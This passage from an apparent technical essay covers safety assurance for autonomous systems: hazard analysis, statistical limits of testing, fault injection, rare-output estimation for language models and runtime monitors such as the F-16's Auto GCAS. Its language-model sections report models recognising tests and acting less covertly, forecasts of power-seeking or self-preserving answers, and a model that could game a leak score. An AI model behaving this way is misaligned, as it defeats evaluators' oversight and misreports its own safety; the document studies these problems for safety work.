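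Analysts also cannot prove that they have found everything. Diemert and Weber listed 8 unsafe control actions and 12 scenarios for a simplified water heater, and 45 unsafe control actions and 60 scenarios for an underwater vehicle. They stopped at one or two scenarios for most actions because there were too many possible combinations. FMEA and fault trees cannot prove that an analysis is complete either, though a finished table or a calculated probability can make it look complete. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, suggest recording specific reasons for doubt, such as untreated hazards or personal bias, and building a counter-case to try to refute the safety claim.

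### Human-machine teams and systems that change themselves

Many problems between people and automation are matters of degree, such as advice that comes slightly too late or changes too often. Larwood and colleagues extend hazard analysis to these problems. They draw the human and the machine as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and mark each point where one passes something to the other. At each point, analysts ask how the machine's output could be wrong, unstable or overconfident, and whether the person might misuse or ignore it. They then trace each problem back to its causes and forward to its effects.

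In an invented example, Larwood and colleagues consider software that advises air traffic controllers on landing order. An aircraft asks to land unexpectedly, and the software recommends a new sequence that takes too long to understand. A busy controller may accept it anyway. If this happens often, the controller may stop reading the recommendations, even when they are good. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for the tracing, and haven't shown that their approach finds problems in a real system.

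A machine may also have several supervisors, some of them automatic. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed a proposed flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a human leader. Software can alter the network's commands to prevent a collision, a further set of limits can shut off the experiment, and a safety pilot can take over at any time. Hobbs and colleagues looked for unsafe commands and feedback among all of these, including the people, while the system was still unbuilt and easy to change.

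Systems that reconfigure themselves are harder to analyse, because the design under study may not be the one in operation later. Diemert and Weber therefore treat the part that makes the changes as a controller that can itself cause hazards. What analysts must examine depends on how much the designers settled in advance:

- If every configuration is safe in all conditions, analysts mainly ask whether the system could apply one that isn't on the list.
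- If a configuration is safe only in certain conditions, they also ask whether the system's information about those conditions could be wrong or out of date.
- If the system creates new configurations while it runs, they also ask whether its goals could conflict and whether it would reach a safe fallback in time.

In one scenario, an underwater vehicle's sensor slows down. The vehicle adapts, but its stored figures for the sensor's accuracy at each speed are wrong, so it picks a speed that is too high and records bad measurements. Amazon's October 2025 outage was a case of outdated information, since the slow installer had checked its plan against conditions that had since changed.

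### Learning from precursors

Many serious failures have precursors, so analysts don't have to imagine every scenario. They can compare each precursor with the existing analysis. If no scenario matches it, the analysis has a gap. If a scenario does match, they can check whether the planned safeguard worked or somebody improvised.

The Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, was a clear precursor. The same aircraft had the same false sensor reading, shaking control column and repeated nose-down trim. According to the NTSB, the crew noticed after several activations that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut off the electric trim, then switched it back on, and the problem returned almost at once. He cut it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

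The captain had in effect run an experiment that identified the automatic trim as the source of the trouble. His flight also contradicted Boeing's safety assessment. It showed that one bad sensor could produce the uncommanded trim and the misleading alerts together, which the simulator tests had left out. The crew also needed several activations to recognise the problem and worked through three checklists, whereas Boeing had assumed they would act immediately. Little of this could inform anyone's analysis, because the captain didn't report the remedy.

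When a precursor ends without serious harm, people can also mistake it for proof that the safeguards work. Other Shell plants had similar incidents before the Moerdijk explosion, but special conditions at those plants had prevented an explosion. Tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Leveson recommends recording such assumptions during the hazard analysis and watching for signs that they no longer hold, such as the change in the catalyst at Moerdijk.

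In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz show how many contained events one machine can provide. They studied reports on 445 dives by Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that surveys the deep sea, usually for 12 to 24 hours, and counted any departure from the plan as a failure event.

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issues | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
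| Aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

Something went wrong on 192 of Sentry's dives, and 24 of those were aborted. Sentry completed its mission on the other 168, so an engineer who studied only the aborted dives would miss most of the cases worth learning from.

Thierauf and Scheutz describe each event by its cause, the conditions in which it occurred and its effect on the mission. The causes were hardware, software, the environment and people, and none of the four accounted for a majority of events. The conditions are the most useful for finding emergent defects. For instance, two sonar sensors may each work alone but interfere when their timing coincides. But conditions can also mislead. If a sensor always fails deep in a dive, the pressure may be damaging it, or somebody may have set it to switch off after a fixed time.

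On dive 510, a methane sensor on the recovery hook caused enough uneven drag to push Sentry off its survey lines at speeds above 0.6 metres per second, though it still covered all the planned altitudes. The operators limited later surveys to that speed. STPA is meant to produce this kind of constraint, but the operators learned it from a dive that had gone slightly wrong.

The counts should be read with some caution. Two language models sorted the reports but agreed on only 264 of 387 detailed classifications, so Thierauf and Scheutz settled the other 123 by hand. Written reports rarely prove what caused an event, and they leave out anything the operators didn't notice. The 168 completed dives also include some where the plan changed for reasons such as bad weather. Thierauf and Scheutz don't report how many of the 168 had the same mechanism as a later aborted dive, so the number of true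 precursors is unknown.

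## What testing can show about rare failures

A hazard analysis can identify a failure without showing how often it will happen. Testing can measure how often common failures happen, but testers usually see no rare failures and have to work out how much they can conclude from that.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect any other. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n failure-free hours, testers can ask which failure rate would have made such a clean run only 5% likely:

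e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per million hours, testers need about three million hours of operation without a failure. That would take about 342 years with one machine running continuously, or 125 days with a thousand.

If the system fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the testers need 4.7 million hours in total. Even a system three times better than required, with a true rate of one failure per three million hours, has only a 37% chance of completing the original test without failing. To have a 90% chance, it must be about 28 times better than required.

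*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a life-critical system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

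Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

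The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. The benefit depends on how independently the versions fail, and testing can't establish that. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours and two fail together once per 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and testers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate for the system more than 300 times too low. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

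The limit is looser for slow systems that testers can speed up. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Flight control software typically handles at least ten inputs a second, so testers have little to gain by speeding it up. Such software may still be reliable, but testing alone can't show that it is. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

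### What road mileage has shown

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

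The same formula gives much smaller distances for more common harms:

| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These are minimums, because a real fleet will have some crashes. Measuring a rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. After x events, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimated rate. To measure the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

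Driverless fleets have since approached the first of these distances. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, September 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver. At the human rate, about three people would die over that distance. A single death in the fleet would put the upper bound on its death rate at 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. This mileage could therefore show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers only if nobody had died.

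The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than a human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. The margin of error on 185 crashes is roughly 14%, so chance can't explain the difference, although a poorly chosen benchmark could exaggerate it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

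### When past hours stop counting

The rule of three assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same and that failures happen independently. Autonomous systems often violate all of these.

An update changes the system, so strictly speaking the count of test hours starts again. In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day and receive new software every four weeks, each version accumulates 840,000 hours before the next replaces it. Even if no car fails, that driving can't show that a version fails less often than once every 280,000 hours.

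Discarding all earlier experience is too strict if the update is small. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, a researcher describes another approach to the RAND problem, which is to ask how much failure-free driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose engineers think a car fails either once per 100 million hours or once per 100,000. If they give the worse rate a 10% chance, 300,000 failure-free hours reduce that chance to about 0.6%. If they start at 50%, the same driving reduces it only to 4.8%. The result depends heavily on the starting confidence, which somebody has to justify by other means. The researcher and colleagues have extended this reasoning to changes in the car or its use, but found that strong claims remain hard to prove.

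A good test record may not hold in new surroundings, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a system completes three million hours without a failure, 3,000 of them in snow. The test bounds the overall failure rate at one per million hours, but the rate in snow at only one per 1,000 hours. If the operator expands to a city where it snows a tenth of the time, the test results no longer rule out a failure every 10,000 hours, a hundred times the original bound.

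Testers can't try every condition. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) point out that the world keeps producing new objects and events, and that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Even a valet-parking robot may encounter a child left in the car or a pet asleep under it. Twenty such conditions, each present or absent, make more than a million combinations.

Total driving hours are a poor measure of testing when one event can make many cars fail at once. A thousand cars can complete three million hours in 125 days, but if the city averages one major blackout a year, there is a 71% chance that none occurs in that time. Adding cars doesn't increase the number of blackouts, so testers need to count blackouts when they assess common-mode failures like the December 2025 robotaxi jam.

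### Causing faults on purpose

Testers can also create the conditions for a rare failure instead of waiting for them. In fault injection, they give a system false readings or corrupt its data, then observe how it responds.

Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, tested an early version of openpilot, open-source software that can steer, accelerate and brake some production cars. In their simulator, a car travelling at 60 mph followed another that drove slowly, changed speed or stopped. They falsified the radar, camera, speed and steering data and checked whether the following car got too close, stopped for no reason or left its lane.

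They used STPA to decide when to inject each fault. One trigger was the car being close to the vehicle in front and gaining on it. For comparison, they injected the same number of faults at random times.

| | Guided by STPA | Random times |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted injections | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults activated | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards as a share of activated faults | 35.8% | 29.0% |
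| Hazards without an alert | 402 | 877 |

Rubaiyat and colleagues tentatively concluded that guidance helps, since a larger share of the guided faults that activated caused hazards. But over a third of the guided faults never met their trigger condition, so random timing produced more hazards from the same number of attempts. The comparison is also uneven, because random faults lasted until the end of the run and guided ones lasted only while the trigger condition held. Guidance didn't raise the share for radar faults, where 28.9% of the 714 activated guided faults caused hazards, against 31.5% with random timing.

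Openpilot had a camera estimate of the distance ahead, but it relied mainly on radar, and good camera data didn't prevent collisions when the radar was wrong. Testing each sensor separately wouldn't have revealed this. In the guided runs, 30.5% of hazards came without an alert. When there was an alert, it came 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before the hazard on average, depending on the scenario. Drivers in other studies took about 2.7 seconds on average just to begin a takeover.

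These percentages give the chance of a hazard once a fault has occurred. To find how often hazards happen on the road, engineers also need to know how often faults occur, which a fault injection experiment can't measure. If radar faults of these kinds occurred once per 10,000 hours, a 28.9% chance of a hazard would mean one hazard about every 35,000 hours.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in the test, then corrects the result for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. Testers run k scenarios and set h(x) to 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. Their estimate of the real failure probability is

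p̂ = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is the weight given to each failure, so a failure in a scenario that the test made a thousand times too common counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car on one trip in 10,000, and a simulation makes this happen on half of all trips. Each collision after a fall then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000. If 100 of 1,000 simulated trips end in a collision with the cyclist, the estimated rate is (100/5,000) ÷ 1,000, or one collision per 50,000 trips. If falls occurred at their real rate in the simulation, testers would have to simulate about five million trips to see 100 collisions.

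The estimate is correct on average only if the test can produce every scenario in which the system might fail. If the simulation includes fallen cyclists but no fallen trees, the estimate leaves out collisions with fallen trees, and more runs will not reveal the omission. Scenarios that the test makes too rare have very large weights, so the estimate can look stable for thousands of runs and then jump when the system fails in one of them.

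### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling works best when testers already know roughly which conditions lead to failure. Adaptive stress testing searches for those conditions. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by collecting rewards. The search works as follows:

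1. At each time step, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a sensor error.
2. The simulator works out how the system under test responds and whether a failure has occurred.
3. The search program earns a reward for causing a failure and a larger one if the disturbances were likely.
4. It repeats this over many runs and favours choices that earned more.

The search looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂, …, x_T that ends in failure. In practice it can add up log probabilities, log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T), which gives each step its own score.

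A search that isn't rewarded for finding likely failures tends to find absurd ones, such as a car that crashes because every pedestrian in the city steps out at once. Suppose a drone crashes after either one violent gust, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or three moderate gusts in a row, each with an independent probability of 1 in 10. The second path has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the search should prefer it. Many emergent defects similarly arise from a series of events that don't look alarming individually.

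Lee and colleagues introduced the method to test a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft, looking for the most likely flight paths that led to a mid-air collision. Testers can use the search program on software whose internal workings they can't inspect.

A search for the most likely path to failure gives engineers a scenario to study. It doesn't give an overall failure rate, because many less likely paths may together be more probable than the most likely one. A search that finds no failure may have stopped too early. Which path counts as most likely also depends on the probabilities that testers assign to disturbances, and these are hard to estimate for the rare events that matter.

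### From the simulator to the road

Fault injection, importance sampling and adaptive stress testing usually rely on a simulator, which includes only what somebody built into it. For example, the smart-home conflict between the sprinkler app and the leak app would never appear in a simulator that doesn't model water on the floor. A simulator can also produce failures that the real system doesn't have, and checking them wastes scarce time on the test track.

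Testers can correct a simulator by running some scenarios both in simulation and for real. In the simplest version,

real failure rate ≈ simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result)

In a hypothetical case, a simulated car fails in 4% of 100,000 scenarios. Engineers repeat 200 of those scenarios on a track with a real car. The simulated car failed in 10 of the 200, but the real car fails in only 6, all of them among those 10. The simulator therefore overestimated the failure rate in this sample by 4/200, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting this from 4% gives an estimated real rate of 2%. Because the correction is based on only four disagreements, the estimate could easily be off by a percentage point.

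The rule of three applies here too. The 200 track tests revealed no failure that the simulator had missed, but such failures could still occur in up to 1.5% of scenarios. That is very weak assurance for a system that has to be safe millions of times in a row.

Recent methods compare simulated and real results to choose the next real test. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method that uses a few real results to estimate where the simulator's risk predictions are wrong, then selects scenarios that are realistic, likely to cause failures and different from one another. In driving, robotic manipulation and four-legged walking tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

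*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects a predictive model during testing. It retrains the model when there are many results and reweights its predictions when there are few. This method also found failures more efficiently, but a poor initial model can slow the correction in highly complex systems. Both methods make better use of a limited number of real tests, but neither can direct testers to a danger that the simulator omits and the first few real tests miss.

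### Rare outputs from language models

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability per request by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. A language model that fails once in 10 million requests would probably pass a test of 100,000, but at a billion requests a day it would fail about 100 times daily. The number of failures also depends on whether only harmful replies count or gibberish does too.

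Part of the risk comes from chance, because a model's answers to the same prompt usually vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests they had been trained to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

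Making ten thousand attempts per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activity, collected answers from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it. The resulting estimates agreed with the brute-force ones but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

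The method could be checked only where brute-force sampling had found a harmful answer, so requests for which 10,000 attempts produced none were left out. Estimates for the rarest outputs are therefore the least tested. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses outputs this rare, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical.

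Testers can learn more from rewording a request than from repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording raised the probability from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to the public.

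### Forecasting the worst prompt

Developers who have tested a thousand prompts want to know how bad the worst result from a billion will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, adapted extreme-value theory to this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Extreme-value theory is a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, and engineers can use it to estimate a flood higher than any on record.

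For each prompt, they measure p, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This gives useful information even when every reply in the test was safe, because a prompt with a 1% chance of causing harm is closer to causing it than one with a 0.001% chance. They convert p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share is nearly a straight line at the high end:

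log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Only one prompt in n scores above the level at which S = 1/n, so the forecast for that level is

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

So −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. The invented example below uses a factor of 0.75.

| Prompts this bad or worse | Chance of a harmful reply | Basis |
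|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 10 million | 11% | Forecast |

None of the 1,000 prompts in this test was likely to cause harm, but the line predicts that a large deployment will include some prompts with an 11% chance of causing harm.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

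The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by more than three on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

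Researchers also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does as an agent with real permissions.

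### When deployment differs from the test

The forecast assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. In deployment, however, users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the two distributions differ, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests.

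*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a forecast can fail even when test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Suppose one kind of prompt is very dangerous but makes up only 0.01% of prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts probably contains none, so the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the fitted line describes only those. A deployment of a million prompts will contain about 100 of the dangerous kind.

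Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on eleven models, using real user prompts marked as toxic. For every model, it underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. This is a narrow measure of harm, but forecasts that are too low make a model seem safer than it is.

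Even a small difference between the test and deployment distributions can make a forecast wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart once the deployment is large enough. Developers therefore can't justify a forecast just by showing that their test prompts look like real ones on the whole.

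To fix this, they retrain the model until its worst behaviour follows the forecast line. Retraining cut the average squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, and it made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler form of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

The training needs careful constraints. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed one, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. A model could also learn to score well without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password in a later part of its reply that the score doesn't cover. They checked longer replies for such leaks and found none. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the method is unproven on much larger models.

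### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Test prompts can contain clues that they are tests, such as an implausible company or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025 that some models' written reasoning described the situation as probably a test, and that this awareness made them less likely to act covertly. Training that rewards good behaviour in obvious tests could have the same effect without any intent to deceive.

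Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test prompts and never misbehaves on those, but recognises nothing as a test in real use. If testers see no failures in n prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in deployment is

3 / ((1 − r) × n)

If the model recognises 99% of the prompts as tests, a million prompts provide only as much evidence as 10,000 that it doesn't recognise. Testers don't know what share the model recognises, and it may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

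Importance sampling and extreme-value forecasts both start from how the model behaves during the test, so an estimate of a one-in-a-million failure rate may be accurate for test conditions but far too low for real use.

More realistic tests should help. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or running a small trial with real users, mainly so that the prompts resemble those in deployment. Such prompts should also contain fewer signs that they are part of a test. Realistic tests are harder to arrange for agents. It is too risky to test whether an agent will delete a production database by giving it access to a real one, so testers have to build a substitute. The agent may then detect that the customers are invented or that the records all date from the same afternoon.

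## Runtime monitors, automatic recovery and limits on authority

Since tests can't rule out every rare failure, engineers also prepare to contain failures as they happen. In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted monitor watches a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, and switches to a safe action when the system nears a limit. Other safeguards restrict what a system can do or make its actions reversible.

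### A filter between controller and machine

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial for control engineers, describe runtime assurance as a filter on the controller's commands. It has four parts:

- The untrusted controller does the job and proposes each command. It can be a neural network, an off-the-shelf autopilot or a human pilot.
- The monitor checks the system's state and where the proposed command could take it.
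- The switching rule determines whether the command goes through.
- The backup action, such as full braking or a climb, replaces any command that doesn't.

Some filters adjust a command instead of replacing it. If a controller commands a 10-degree turn and only 6 degrees is safe, the filter reduces the aircraft's turn to 6 degrees.

Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup to a high standard, which is easier because these parts only have to do the job safely, not well. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification still holds when developers change the controller. Test mileage, by contrast, loses much of its value with every update. Hobbs and colleagues add that the controller still needs to be reasonably safe by itself.

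### When the backup must take over

A monitor that waits until something is visibly wrong will usually act too late. It has to act while the system is still in the safe set, and that set must be stricter than the one defined earlier. The physical point of no return is where no possible command can prevent failure, but the monitor can use only its backup. If the backup can brake but not swerve, the monitor's point of no return comes earlier.

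Let S be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. Let τ be the total delay between a change in the world and the moment the backup takes effect, including the time for sensing, computing and moving the controls. Let R(x, τ) be every state the system could reach within that delay, starting from the measured state x and allowing for measurement errors and the worst commands the controller might give. The rule is then:

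keep the untrusted controller in charge only while R(x, τ) lies entirely inside S

For an aircraft, S can be very hard to calculate in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the current state many times a second. It checks that the predicted path avoids all harm and ends in a state where the system can remain safe, such as a standstill.

### A braking example

Suppose an automated car drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup action is to brake at 8 metres per second every second. (All the numbers here are invented.) The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, needs another 0.1 seconds to process each reading, and has to wait 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take hold. The total delay τ is 0.5 seconds. In that time a faulty controller might accelerate at a = 2 metres per second every second. The distance reading can be wrong by e =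 1 metre. With v for speed and b for braking, the monitor must switch when the measured distance falls to

d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b + e

The car covers 10.25 metres during the delay and reaches 21 metres per second. It needs another 27.6 metres to stop from that speed, and possible measurement error adds 1 metre, so the monitor must switch at 38.8 metres.

| What the monitor allows for | Distance at which it switches |
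|---|---|
| Dry road, no delay or error | 25.0 m |
| Dry road, with delay and error | 38.8 m |
| Wet road (half the braking), with delay and error | 66.4 m |

A designer who forgot the delay would set the switch at 25 metres, and the car could hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second (32 mph).

The wet-road setting is safe on both wet and dry roads but causes needless interventions. Suppose a properly working controller starts to brake gently 55 metres from the obstacle, which would stop the car 5 metres short of it. The dry-road monitor never intervenes, but the wet-road monitor brakes hard at 66 metres every time, before the controller acts. Engineers call this a nuisance activation. A monitor that measures the road's grip can avoid it, but its safety then also depends on that measurement.

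### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The best-documented example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in September 2014. The untrusted controller here is the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system uses the aircraft's position and performance, along with a stored terrain map, to predict whether a collision is imminent. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

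In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed orders to recover as the aircraft passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. An automatic voice warning also sounded in the cockpit. According to the aviation site Fighter Sweep, Auto GCAS took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

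According to these figures, the automatic recovery came only about four seconds after the instructor's first call. The instructor had detected the problem and knew the remedy but could not move the controls, and the student could not respond to any warning. Auto GCAS did not have to diagnose the problem, because the same manoeuvre works whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking the wrong way.

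*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that the rescue was considered the system's fourth confirmed save as of September 2016. Lockheed Martin now says the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three saved F-22s, one flown by a disoriented pilot in Alaska. DefenceTalk reported an early forecast that the system would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the aircraft's remaining life, so it has already exceeded the forecast for people. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will also install the system on two of its aircraft types.

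A count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, and some of the pilots might have recovered without it. But an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground has little chance of recovering alone, and Popular Science describes two more such cases over Nevada within about six months. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. However, the laboratory helped develop the system, and a dozen saves are too few to confirm such a precise figure.

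### Keeping nuisance activations low

Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose. A system that interrupted them regularly would be dangerous in combat, and they would probably switch it off. Auto GCAS reduces this risk by acting at the last instant and letting the pilot override it.

Acting late works for the same reason as the dry-road setting in the braking example. Most pilots in a steep dive intend to pull up, and the longer the system waits, the more of them will already have done it themselves. When only an immediate, hard pull can still prevent a crash, a pilot who hasn't started one probably needs help.

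Acting this late leaves a thin margin. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft would have lost roughly 1,000 feet of height with each further second of delay, so the remaining 3,000 feet amounted to about three seconds. Such a late response is reasonable only if the system has accurate data on where the ground is and how quickly the aircraft can pull up.

Lockheed Martin doesn't give a rate of nuisance activations. The Fighter Sweep writer interviewed several current and former F-16 pilots and had not met one who disliked the system. Pilots would probably dislike it if it often interfered, but a few interviews can't replace a measured rate.

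### What ASTM F3269 requires

Engineers had the basic idea well before Auto GCAS. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 proposal for control systems. They helped revise the aviation standard their paper is named after, now published as ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM, an international standards body, wrote the standard mainly for unmanned aircraft whose makers want to use machine learning or commercial products that they can't certify in the traditional way.

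The standard calls the backup a recovery function and adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor uses it, for instance by comparing independent measurements to see whether they are physically consistent. Designers must develop all these trusted parts to the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that this is the level the untrusted function would have needed.

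Designers must also set two limits. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, and crossing it starts a recovery. The outer limit marks the edge of safe operation, and if the aircraft crosses it, the runtime assurance system has failed. To place the threshold, designers have to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, which is what τ is for in the braking example.

The aircraft may operate only where it has both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the conditions each monitor covers, and F₁, F₂ and so on are those each recovery function covers, the permitted conditions are

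(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …)

For example, a hypothetical delivery drone can detect a navigation fault anywhere on its route, but its only recovery function is to land. It can't land safely on a motorway, so its designers must give it another recovery function or keep it away from motorways.

The standard requires a rule for choosing between monitors when they disagree, so that exactly one source controls the aircraft at any time. Uber's test car in Tempe had no such rule.

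The standard is less strict about false alarms. It recommends that designers choose a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth, but it sets no figure, and neither recommendation is mandatory.

### Where runtime assurance fails

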